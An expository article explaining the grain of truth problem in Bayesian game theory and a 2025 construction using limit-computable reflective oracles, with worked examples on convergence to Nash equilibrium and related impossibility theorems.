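# Limit-Computable Grains of Truth: How Bayesian Players Can Learn to Predict Each Other in Any Computable Game

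## The grain of truth problem and what the 2025 paper adds

The grain of truth problem in game theory concerns players who learn to predict one another as they play. Each player starts with beliefs about how the others will behave, updates them by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions that look best given those beliefs. The problem is to find a set of strategies, wide enough to be interesting, such that players who spread their beliefs over the set also play strategies from it. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed what such players would achieve. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed such a set, containing every computable strategy.

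### Two players who simulate each other

Suppose two players are computer programs and each has the other's code. The obvious plan for player 1 is to run player 2's program and choose the best reply to its move. This works if player 2 does something simple, such as playing heads in every odd round. It fails if player 2 follows the same plan, because the simulated player 2 starts to simulate player 1, which starts another simulation of player 2, and so on without end. Each simulation has to wait for the one inside it to return a move, so neither program ever moves. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison by asking what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

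Listing the possible opponents does not obviously help. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of earlier work on the problem, explains that the list usually leaves out the opponent's best strategy. If the player adds it, the best strategy against the longer list is again missing. Machine learning has a similar difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that algorithms that anticipate how another agent will learn often implicitly assume that the other agent is not doing the same.

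Classical game theory stops the regress by assuming that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But the players may not be at one. For example, someone who has watched an opponent choose rock in most rounds of rock-paper-scissors has good reason to play paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with equal probability. The Bayesian approach tries to derive equilibrium from learning instead of assuming it.

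### Strategies, games and beliefs

Play goes in rounds. In round t, each player takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, gives the probability π(aₜ | h) of each next action after the player's own history h = a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A multi-player game σ gives the probability of every player's next percept, given the joint history of actions and percepts and the actions just taken. Repeated games, in which the players face the same "stage game" each round, are a special case.

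Player i observes the rules of the game and the other players' habits only through percepts, so the two are hard to tell apart. The subjective environment σᵢ combines them, giving the probability of player i's next percept given that player's own history and latest action. This probability depends on the other players' strategies but not on player i's.

Write V(π, ν) for the expected discounted reward of strategy π in environment ν. A player who is unsure of the environment holds a mixture ξ = Σ w(ν)ν, where w(ν) is the weight currently on ν. A Bayes-optimal strategy maximises V(π, ξ), so it is best by the player's own lights, and it may do badly if those lights are poor. An ε-best response has a tougher standard to meet. Its expected reward must come within ε of the best achievable against what the others actually do:

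max over π of V(π, σᵢ) − V(πᵢ, σᵢ) ≤ ε.

An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is an ε-best response to the rest.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The 1993 theorem links the two standards in infinitely repeated games where each player knows their own payoffs and sees every action the others take. Each player believes that the opponents choose independently of one another, and plays a strategy that is Bayes-optimal given their beliefs. The beliefs must also satisfy absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability under the strategies actually played must have positive probability under every player's beliefs. Under these conditions, for every ε > 0, play is almost surely close from some time on, in a probabilistic sense, to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

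Absolute continuity guarantees that each player's forecasts of future play converge to the truth under Bayesian updating. A player who forecasts almost correctly and responds optimally to the forecast is responding almost optimally to the opponents' actual strategies. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

Absolute continuity is a stronger condition than it seems, because it applies to infinite sequences of play as well as finite ones. Suppose a player is certain that the opponent tosses a fair coin each round, but the opponent always plays heads. Any finite run of heads is consistent with the player's belief, but the infinite run has probability zero under it, and the player goes on giving heads a probability of one half forever. If the player had instead started with a grain of truth, such as a probability of one in a thousand on "always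 heads", the probability of that hypothesis would have risen to about 51 per cent after ten heads and 99.9 per cent after twenty.

The condition is easy to meet when the opponent is fixed. It is harder to meet when the opponent is also a Bayesian, because the strategy that must receive positive probability is then chosen by optimising against the opponent's own beliefs. Several impossibility theorems from 1997 onwards suggested that rich classes of strategies could not satisfy the condition.

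### The property and its strong form

Wyeth and colleagues define the grain of truth property for a class of strategies 𝒫 together with a class of games 𝒢. Pick any player i, any strategies from 𝒫 for the others, and any game from 𝒢. Two things must hold:

- the resulting subjective environment σᵢ is absolutely continuous with respect to player i's beliefs ξᵢ;
- some Bayes-optimal strategy for ξᵢ belongs to 𝒫.

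The second requirement closes the circle. It ensures that a player who optimises stays within the range of what the others consider possible.

The strong form keeps the requirement on the Bayes-optimal strategy but requires ξᵢ to be an explicit mixture that gives the true subjective environment some positive weight w. The true probability of any history is then at most 1/w times the probability under the player's beliefs. Absolute continuity alone does not guarantee such a bound. For example, a player might believe a coin is fair when the real chance of heads in round t is ½ + 1/(2(t+1)). The bias fades quickly enough for absolute continuity to hold, and the player's forecasts become accurate. But the true probability of n heads in a row is (n+2)/2 times the probability under the player's beliefs, and this ratio grows without bound.

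The weaker property is enough for known games. When the players must also learn which game they are in, the convergence proof requires the strong property with its second half modified, so that the strategy that must belong to 𝒫 is a Thompson sampling strategy. This strategy draws one environment from the player's current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again.

### A small class that works

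A single Nash equilibrium has the property trivially, if each player's class contains just that player's equilibrium strategy, but then nobody learns anything. Kalai and Lehrer's own example does involve learning. It is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, here with illustrative rewards (the row player's first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | ¾, ¾ | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | ¼, ¼ |

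The class consists of grim-trigger strategies. Strategy gₜ cooperates before round t and defects from round t onwards, but if the opponent defects sooner, it immediately starts defecting permanently. Strategy g∞ never defects first.

Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the only sensible reply is to defect too. While both players are still cooperating, a player only has to choose when to defect first. So whatever a player believes about the opponent's t, some strategy in the class is a best response.

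Suppose that each round's reward counts nine tenths as much as the previous round's, and that the player gives probability p to the opponent defecting in the next round and 1 − p to the opponent never defecting first. Defecting now earns 1 and then ¼ a round, a discounted total of 3.25. Cooperating until the opponent defects earns 7.5 if the opponent never defects first and 2.775 if the opponent defects next round. The two plans are equally good at p ≈ 0.90, and a third plan, cooperating now and defecting next round, is never the best of the three. Below 0.90 the player follows g∞, and above it a strategy that defects at once. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if both players reason like this, either they cooperate forever or from some round on they both defect forever, and that each outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

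The class has even the strong property, for every prior that gives all its members positive weight. But it is tiny and fits one known game, and adding a single strategy can make it lose the property. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. MIRI describes a player who thinks that the opponent very probably always defects but might be playing tit-for-tat. The player's best plan may be something like defecting until the opponent cooperates and then playing tit-for-tat, which no member of the enlarged class does.

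### Classes that are too large, and three levels of computability

The class of all strategies is the other extreme. It contains every best response, but it is uncountable. With two actions and no percepts, a deterministic strategy is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and there are as many of those as there are real numbers. No prior gives all of them positive probability. For any belief about such sequences, an opponent can always take the action that is less likely under that belief. The belief then gives the opponent's first n moves a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and the whole sequence a probability of zero, so absolute continuity fails.

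There are only countably many programs, so a prior can cover every computable strategy, but the same trick shows that no program can calculate the resulting forecasts. If one could, an opponent could run it and always do the less expected thing. That opponent would be computable, so the player would have to learn to predict it, and could not. The best responses to these forecasts may also be uncomputable. Faster or stronger machines would have the same problem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that if programs are given any deterministic oracle (a device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot), programs with that oracle still cannot compute the best predictor for the enlarged class.

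How far beyond ordinary computation a strategy lies is therefore part of the problem, and the results use three levels.

- A quantity is *estimable* if a program can compute it to any precision chosen in advance. The square root of 2 is an example: ask for a million decimals and the program delivers them.
- It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below without ever revealing how close it is. Take the probability that a certain coin-flipping program eventually halts. One can run it for k steps on every sequence of k flips and count the share of runs that have stopped. The share only rises with k, but a run still going may stop at the next step or never.
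- It is *limit-computable* if a program's successive guesses converge to the right value but never signal that they have arrived. The probability that the same coin-flipping program outputs 1, given that it halts, is of this kind. It is a ratio of two numbers that both creep upwards, so the estimate can swing either way.

Everything estimable is lower semicomputable, and everything lower semicomputable is limit-computable. Leike and colleagues compare a limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which you can stop at any time and still get a preliminary answer. The answer is nearly right if the algorithm has run long enough, but nothing indicates how long that is. "Limit-computable" in the title of the 2025 preprint refers only to this kind of approximation.

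### From 2015 to the 2025 preprint

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, the tool that made progress possible. These oracles answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the same oracle, and they may randomise where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. That first paper dealt with stage games and did not address the grain of truth problem. Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares extended the idea to sequential decisions the same year, and the 2016 conference paper by Leike and colleagues applied it to the grain of truth problem.

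A good deal of what the 2025 abstract announces was already in that conference paper.

| | Leike and colleagues, 2016 | Wyeth and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit-computable reflective oracle | Proved, for a binary alphabet | Extended to larger alphabets |
| Unknown computable games | Thompson sampling players converge to ε-Nash equilibrium | Same result, with a fuller treatment |
| Known repeated games, Bayes-optimal players | Suggested, without a proof | Explicit strategy class and proof of convergence |
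| Players with different action sets | Binary codes, left implicit | Typed oracles |
| Self-prediction | Absent | Application to the agent Self-AIXI |

The row on known games matters most. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, where convergence needed Thompson sampling. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about players who simply maximise expected reward and never explore for exploration's sake, so a result about Thompson samplers does not cover them. The earlier paper did suggest that reflective oracles could satisfy the theorem's conditions, but it neither proved this nor constructed the strategy class explicitly. It also required all players to know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. According to the preprint, the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to the 1993 problem. Leike and Taylor wrote both papers, so they are correcting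 their own work, and the correction conflicts with the 2016 abstract, which announced a solution to the full problem.

The changes to the oracle are more technical. A binary oracle can handle any finite set of actions encoded as strings of bits, but every algorithm then has to work bit by bit. The newer oracles handle actions and percepts directly, and their types distinguish one player's actions from another's and from percepts. The application to self-prediction concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 without showing that any class of strategies contained it, but the oracle-based class does.

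The manuscript is dated September 2024 and was posted as a preprint in August 2025. No journal version seems to have followed. dblp's *Cole Wyeth* page, last updated in February 2026, lists only the preprint. *The Grain of Truth Problem for (Bayesian) Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the University of Waterloo's notice for a May seminar by Wyeth on the same results, doesn't mention a journal either.

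## Reflective oracles and the strategy class built from them

The 2025 construction gives every player's program access to a shared reflective oracle, and the strategy class is everything these programs can compute. The programs are probabilistic Turing machines, which are ordinary programs that can also read random bits. The oracle must be informative enough for players to predict one another, but its answers must be vague enough that no program can contradict them.

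### Queries and cutoffs

A query consists of a program T, an input x, an output symbol a and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. It represents the question of whether T outputs a with probability greater than p on input x. T may itself query the oracle. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. Its answer may be random, with fresh randomness at each call.

Write λ(a | x) for the probability that T, running with the oracle, halts and outputs a on input x. The oracle is reflective if for every T and x there are cutoffs q(a), one for each possible output, such that:

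- the cutoffs sum to 1, and each q(a) is at least λ(a | x);
- the oracle answers 1 whenever p < q(a);
- the oracle answers 0 whenever p > q(a).

At p = q(a) exactly, the oracle may give either answer with any probability.

If T always halts with a valid output, the probabilities λ sum to 1, so the cutoffs must equal them and the oracle's answers are true. If T sometimes runs forever, the cutoffs can take a range of values. Suppose T outputs a with probability 0.5 and b with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then q(a) can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and q(b) is 1 − q(a).

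In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) gave the original definition for programs that halt with probability 1. It had no such slack, but they also proved that oracles of the broader kind exist. Leike and colleagues allowed the oracle to randomise throughout the gap, so in the example it could answer at random for any p from 0.5 to 0.7. Wyeth and colleagues went back to a single cutoff per symbol, which is easier to extend beyond two symbols. The requirement that cutoffs sum to 1 starts to matter with three symbols, because without it the oracle could give a program that never halts a cutoff of 0.9 for each of three outputs.

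Players with different action sets need a typed oracle, whose cutoffs sum to 1 within each type, such as player 2's actions. An output of the wrong type counts as a failure to halt. A separate oracle for each type would be more complicated, because each oracle would have to answer queries about programs that query the others.

### A program that does the opposite

Let T be a program that queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs a with probability greater than ½. T can do this because Kleene's recursion theorem gives programs access to their own code. If the answer is 1, T outputs b, and if the answer is 0, it outputs a. A deterministic oracle therefore has no consistent answer to this query.

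Let r be the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1 to this query. T then outputs a with probability 1 − r, and since T always halts, q(a) = 1 − r. If r were above ½, q(a) would be below the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 0 and r would be 0. If r were below ½, q(a) would be above the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 1 and r would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so every reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability ½, which is allowed because q(a) then equals the threshold and the oracle is free to randomise.

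Other queries need a biased coin. If T uses the threshold 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − r = 0.3, so the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7. T then outputs a with probability exactly 0.3.

### Completing programs that may not halt

The cutoffs form a proper probability distribution even when T's own output probabilities fall short of 1. This distribution is the completion of T, and a program with access to the oracle can find it by binary search. For q(a) = 0.3 the search begins like this:

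| Threshold p | Answer | Remaining range for q(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Ten queries narrow the range to a width of less than 0.001. The search still works if an answer is random. If q(a) were 0.25, the second answer could be random, but both possible ranges would have 0.25 at one end, and all later answers would narrow the range towards that end.

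The search uses T's code but never runs T, so a player can learn what an opponent's program is likely to do without waiting for it to finish. The oracle thereby stops the regress of players simulating each other.

A program can also sample outputs with exactly the completed probabilities, although it can only estimate them. If there are two outputs, a and b, the program reads random bits as the binary digits of a number u between 0 and 1. It outputs a as soon as its estimates show that u is below q(a), and b as soon as they show that u is above q(a). With probability 1, this takes finitely many digits. The completion of T is therefore the output distribution of a different program, which halts with probability 1.

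The strategy class consists of the completions of all programs T₁, T₂, and so on. Because the oracle lets every program yield a strategy, the class doesn't have to be restricted to the programs that always halt, which no algorithm can list.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof looks for answers that agree with the behaviour they produce. Imagine two infinite tables. The first gives, for every query, a candidate probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for every program at every stage of its run, a candidate distribution over its outputs. Each table constrains the other:

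- An entry in the first table must be 1 if the second table puts the output probability above the threshold and 0 if it puts it below. If they are equal, the entry can be anything from 0 to 1.
- An entry in the second table must match the entries for the program's next step. After a coin flip it is the average of the two continuations, and after an oracle call it is their average weighted by the first table. A program that halts with output a gives a probability 1.

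These rules turn any pair of tables into a set of revised pairs. If a pair belongs to its own set of revisions, its first table describes a reflective oracle and its second contains the cutoffs. The completion of a program in an endless loop is arbitrary because the rules require only that its entry stay the same from one step to the next.

The Kakutani–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. It requires each pair's set of permitted revisions to be non-empty, closed and convex, and the map from pairs to these sets to have a closed graph. Randomisation makes the sets convex. Without it, the permitted revisions at a tie would be only 0 and 1 instead of the whole interval between them. The theorem would then not apply, and the program that does the opposite shows that a fixed point might not exist.

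For larger alphabets, Wyeth and colleagues restrict each entry in the second table to distributions that sum to 1, or that sum to 1 within each type. The rest of the proof is nearly the same as the original. Neither proof gives a method for finding the oracle.

### Computing an oracle in the limit

In 2016, Leike and colleagues gave a method for a binary alphabet. It lists all queries in a computable order. A k-partial oracle answers only the first k of them, and its probabilities of answering 1 are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ such partial oracles, which is 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and about 10³⁰ for k = 10.

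A finite calculation can check whether a partial oracle is consistent so far. It runs each program in the first k queries for k steps on every possible string of random bits. These runs use the partial oracle's own answers, with their probabilities reduced slightly to allow for rounding. Unfinished runs and calls to later queries are treated as producing no output, so the calculation gives lower bounds on the output probabilities. For a query that compares the probability of output a with p, the partial oracle fails if the lower bound for a is above p and the answer is not 1, or if the lower bounds for the other outputs leave less than p for a and the answer is not 0. In the version for larger alphabets, the answers must also fit a single cutoff for each output, and it must still be possible for the cutoffs to sum to 1.

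A partial oracle at level k + 1 extends one at level k if each of the first k answers changes by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. For example, if the query that needs the answer 0.7 came first in the list, rounding to the nearest grid point would give ½, ¾, ¾ and 11/16 at the first four levels, and each change would be small enough. The algorithm picks a consistent partial oracle at level 1, then a consistent extension of it, and so on. When there is no consistent extension, it backtracks and tries another branch.

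The search never runs out of branches, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers at each level gives an infinite chain of consistent extensions. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, and the search doesn't need to return to one whose extensions have all failed, so it can't keep revising the same level forever. The choice at level 1 eventually stops changing, then the choice at level 2, and so on. The answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle.

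But the algorithm never indicates that a choice is final, and a branch that has survived a million levels may fail at the next. Once the first k levels have settled, the answers there are within 2⁻ᵏ of their limits, but no program can always recognise when this has happened. If one could, the oracle would be computable, and a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online post, describes a computable variant that only answers questions about programs that run for a sufficiently short time.

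A similar argument shows that no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. If one could, it would also work with the limit-computable oracle, and we could use it to compute that oracle's answers to any chosen precision. A program could again compute the oracle's answer about itself and contradict it.

### Best responses stay in the class

For a fixed reflective oracle, if the game is computable and the opponents' strategies belong to the class, a player can estimate the probabilities in their subjective environment. From these they can estimate the value V(a) of taking action a now and playing optimally afterwards, by looking a fixed number of rounds ahead and bounding the contribution of later rewards. If each round's reward counts nine tenths as much as the previous round's, and values lie between 0 and 1, rewards more than 44 rounds ahead contribute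 less than 0.01. The calculation is finite but infeasible in practice, because with two actions and two percepts there are about 3 × 10²⁶ histories of 44 rounds.

Estimates are enough to find the best action unless two actions have exactly the same value. In that case, a program that refines its estimates until one value is clearly larger will run forever. It could stop at some level of precision and pick either action, but it would sometimes pick a slightly worse one, and the grain of truth property requires an exactly optimal strategy.

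Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by using the oracle to compare the actions. The player constructs a program that outputs a with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2 and otherwise outputs b, and asks the oracle whether the probability of a is greater than ½. If V(a) = 0.62 and V(b) = 0.58, the probability is 0.52, so the oracle must answer 1 and the player takes a. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.48, so the oracle must answer 0 and the player takes b. If both values are 0.6, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are optimal, so the player can follow either answer. With more than two actions, the player compares each one with the best so far.

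When several players choose this way, the oracle can supply their randomness. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Let r and s be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. For player 1, heads is worth s and tails is worth 1 − s, so the formula gives (s − (1 − s) + 1)/2 = s, and player 1 asks the oracle whether s is greater than ½. Player 2 asks whether 1 − r is greater than ½. The only consistent answers give r = s = ½, which is the Nash equilibrium.

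Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one-shot play based on such queries is always a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, any equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. So if a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach, provided they all use the same oracle.

### A belief that covers the whole class

So far the player has known the opponents' strategies. A player who doesn't know them needs a belief that covers the whole class and is simple enough to respond to by the same method. Wyeth and colleagues construct a dominant mixture ζ, a strategy in the class that gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. ("Dominant" here has nothing to do with dominant strategies in game theory.)

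If the weights w(π) are estimable and sum to 1, the ordinary weighted sum of the strategies works. But the priors common in this field favour simple hypotheses. Kusum, for example, weights each hypothesis by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description. A program can only approximate such weights from below, and they may sum to less than 1, in which case the weighted sum is not a proper probability distribution. The oracle can't always complete it, because completion needs a program that samples from it one action at a time, and there may not be one. The probability of the next action is a ratio of two sums, and a program can only approach each sum from below. If the current bounds are 0.2 for the numerator and 0.4 for the denominator, the estimated ratio is 0.5. If the denominator then rises to 0.5 while the numerator stays at 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.4, so the program may already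 have given the action too much probability.

The solution is a program Q that refers to its own completion, ζ. Hold the percepts fixed and write π(a₁…aₜ) for the probability that π takes the actions a₁…aₜ. After history h, Q outputs aₜ with probability

λ(aₜ | h) = Σ w(π) π(a₁…aₜ) / ζ(a₁…aₜ₋₁).

Q can still only approximate the numerator from below, but it can estimate the denominator to any precision by binary search, using oracle queries about itself on the earlier rounds. These queries cause no regress because Q never runs a copy of itself. Q can therefore approximate the ratio from below, which is enough for sampling.

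Since completion can only add probability, ζ(aₜ | h) is at least λ(aₜ | h). Dominance follows in a few steps:

ζ(a₁…aₜ) = ζ(a₁…aₜ₋₁) · ζ(aₜ | h)

≥ ζ(a₁…aₜ₋₁) · λ(aₜ | h)

= Σ w(π) π(a₁…aₜ)

≥ w(π) π(a₁…aₜ) for any particular π in the class.

For example, suppose there are only two strategies, "always heads" with weight 0.5 and "always tails" with weight 0.25. In round 1, Q outputs heads with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.25, and otherwise runs forever. Say the oracle completes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. After heads, Q outputs heads again with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which the oracle might complete to 0.9. The mixture then gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, more than the required 0.5.

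A player can model each opponent as playing ζ. In a known repeated game with computable rewards, the resulting subjective environment is estimable with the oracle, so the tie-breaking query gives an optimal response within the class. The opponents' actual strategies are also in the class, so ζ dominates them and both halves of the grain of truth property hold.

Kusum proved that, with one fixed oracle, any hypothesis a program can compute from the dominant predictor's forecasts is already in the corresponding class of hypotheses. Conversely, some dominant predictor has forecasts from which a program can compute every hypothesis in the class. Kusum constructs it by storing the other hypotheses' probabilities in the predictor's forecasts after certain rarely seen histories. This changes at most one forecast along any sequence, and no sequence loses more than two thirds of its original probability.

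### How large the class is

For any reflective oracle, the class contains every estimable strategy. It also contains strategies that are not estimable, such as ζ, which is not estimable because no program can calculate forecasts that cover every computable strategy. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every strategy in the class.

Whether a strategy belongs to the class can depend on the oracle. One can choose in advance any way for the oracle to complete a program that never halts, and the existence proof shows that the remaining answers can be filled in consistently. So every strategy belongs to the class for some oracle, even a strategy whose actions reveal which programs halt. No single oracle's class contains every strategy, because there are only countably many programs. Wyeth and colleagues ask which strategies belong to the class for every oracle. All estimable strategies do,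 but it is not known whether any others do.

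## Convergence to equilibrium in known and unknown games

The strength of the results for the oracle-based class depends on whether the players start out knowing each other's strategies, only the game, or neither. From here on, a value is the discounted total reward divided by the sum of the discount weights, so a reward of ¾ in every round has a value of ¾.

### Players who know each other's strategies

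If everyone's strategy is known, each player's optimal strategy depends on the others' strategies, which in turn depend on it. Wyeth and colleagues handle the circle with a program that refers to itself. They already have a method that turns the code of a game and of all the strategies in it into the code of a best response for player i. The new program, when run for player i,

1. obtains its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem;
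2. writes down the strategies that this code gives to all the players;
3. applies the best-response method to that list and follows the result.

Every step halts because the best-response method only queries the oracle about the other programs and never runs them. Each player plays a best response to the others' actual strategies, so every computable game has a Nash equilibrium inside the class. The strategies are also optimal after histories that never occur, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect and no player relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out.

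As in one-shot play, the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium this is. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, the program could defect in every round or play grim trigger.

### Players who know the game but not each other

In a known repeated game, each player models every opponent as playing the dominant mixture ζ and plays a best response to that belief. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies if four conditions hold.

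- Players know their own rewards and see all actions. This is part of the setting, with the added restriction that the rewards are computable.
- Beliefs about different opponents are independent. They are, because each opponent gets a separate copy of ζ.
- Each player's strategy is exactly optimal given their beliefs. The tie-breaking query provides such a strategy, and it belongs to the class.
- Beliefs satisfy absolute continuity. They do, because ζ dominates the opponents' actual strategies. If there are two opponents and the guaranteed fraction is 1/1000 for each, the player's beliefs give every history at least a millionth of its true probability.

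The last bound also limits how wrong the forecasts can be. Relative entropy measures the error in each round as the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability. In the example, the expected errors over the whole infinite game add up to at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The forecasts must therefore become accurate, but the bound does not determine when.

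Play therefore ends up ε-close to play in some ε-Nash equilibrium. In Kalai and Lehrer's definition, this means that, once we exclude a set of futures with total probability below ε, the probability of every remaining event under actual play is within a factor of 1 ± ε of its probability under the equilibrium.

This result is about play, and the strategies behind it may not be in equilibrium. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma both use the same strategy: defect until the opponent cooperates, then cooperate until the opponent defects again. Each assigns a 3 per cent probability to the opponent using this strategy and otherwise expects the opponent to defect forever. Cooperating once as a test loses ¼ immediately and gains ½ in every later round if it works, so at a discount factor of 0.9 it is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 5.6 per cent. Neither player therefore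 tries it, and both defect forever. They play as they would in the Nash equilibrium where both always defect, but either could raise their value from 0.25 to 0.675 by cooperating from now on. They never find this out, because correctly predicting that the opponent will keep defecting doesn't reveal how the opponent would respond to cooperation.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues concluded from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that each player's strategy eventually becomes an ε-best response. The example contradicts this. The 2025 version makes only the weaker claim about play.

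### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a hard test because in its only equilibrium both players randomise, and Bayesian players have no reason to do so. A player who thinks the opponent will play heads with probability 0.51 has a single best action, and at exactly 0.5 both actions are equally good. The theorem still implies that play approaches fifty-fifty.

To see how close to ½ the probability of heads must be, suppose that in an ε-Nash equilibrium player 2 is about to play heads with probability ½ + δ. Player 1 could play heads now and toss a fair coin in every later round, for a value of ½ + (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. Player 1's equilibrium value is at most ε lower than this. Player 2's is at least ½ − ε, because tossing a fair coin guarantees ½. The two values sum to 1, so δ is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.02. Wyeth and colleagues describe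 the result for discount factors near 0, but this argument works for any fixed discount factor below 1.

The randomness comes from the oracle. When it completes the program behind ζ, it can make the forecast for heads exactly ½. The player's two actions then have equal value, and the oracle may answer the tie-breaking query at random. A player who always broke ties in favour of heads would be just as rational, but that strategy might be outside the class, and the opponent might then never learn to predict it.

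### Two impossibility theorems

John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 seem to rule this out. They cover repeated games such as matching pennies, where no action is weakly dominant and a fixed action guarantees less than a player could secure by anticipating the opponents. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- learnability: each player learns to predict the others' actions;
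- caution and symmetry: the set is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming its actions;
- purity: for some ε > 0, every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart in the set that only takes actions to which the random one gives a probability above ε;
- consistency: each player always has an ε-best response in the set.

The conflict in matching pennies is roughly as follows. A nearly optimal strategy for player 1 has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the original takes fairly often, so the counterpart should be nearly optimal too. By caution and symmetry, the opponent's options include a strategy that beats this counterpart in every round. But once player 1 has learned to predict that opponent, the counterpart can't be nearly optimal, because it always loses.

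The oracle-based class violates purity. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, and all programs are listed as T₁, T₂, and so on. In round t, strategy π queries the oracle on whether Tₜ outputs 1 with probability greater than ½ on the current history, then plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any deterministic strategy in the class is computed by some program on the list, say the 50th. In round 50, π is certain to take the other action, so no deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions that π might take.

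This fully answers the theorem, but Nachbar's argument still applies to any class whose random strategies have deterministic counterparts. Convergence therefore depends on random choices that a player can't replace with fixed ones and remain predictable.

A different obstacle comes from uncertainty about payoffs. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) perturb each player's payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, if the reward for matching on heads is 1.003 instead of 1, player 1 is indifferent only when forecasting heads with probability exactly 1/2.003. Because the perturbations are random, the forecast equals this value with probability zero, so rational players almost never randomise. If they also predicted each other well, each would exploit the other's next move, and the predictions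 would fail. Forecasts are therefore substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. In the abstract of a working paper, Foster and Young stress that this holds whatever learning rule the players use.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and every member has positive prior probability, so arbitrary real perturbations can't occur. They add that the oracle influences the forecasts enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

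The first part of the reply excludes Foster and Young's case instead of solving it. Computable numbers have probability zero under any continuous distribution, so almost every perturbed game falls outside the theorem. The theorem does cover payoffs with any finite number of decimals, using the same oracle for all of them, but learning is slower with more decimals. Each extra random decimal makes a typical strategy about ten times less probable under a prior that favours simplicity, which adds about 2.3 to the bound on total forecasting error. With infinitely many random decimals, there is no bound. The second part of the reply is stronger, but it depends on all players using the same oracle, an assumption that the next section examines.

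### Why Bayes-optimal players may stop exploring

Now suppose that the players don't know the game or even that other players exist. The game need not be repeated. Each player's beliefs cover the reflective class of environments, which contains every environment that a program with a typed oracle can compute. This class includes each player's subjective environment, so every player has a grain of truth.

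That isn't enough for Bayes-optimal players. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior that can make a player follow almost any computable strategy π. The construction takes an ordinary mixture ξ and adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the player follows π, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Since ν and ξ make identical predictions while the player follows π, their relative weights never change. Even if deviating would earn a perfect reward in ξ, its expected value is only ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09 when ε = 0.1. The player therefore follows π as long as π's expected value is above ε.

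Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3, though either could win every round by changing strategy. Both continue forever if their dogmatic priors make them expect permanent punishment for deviating. Players who know the payoffs can't have this problem, because they know that no action leads to permanent punishment.

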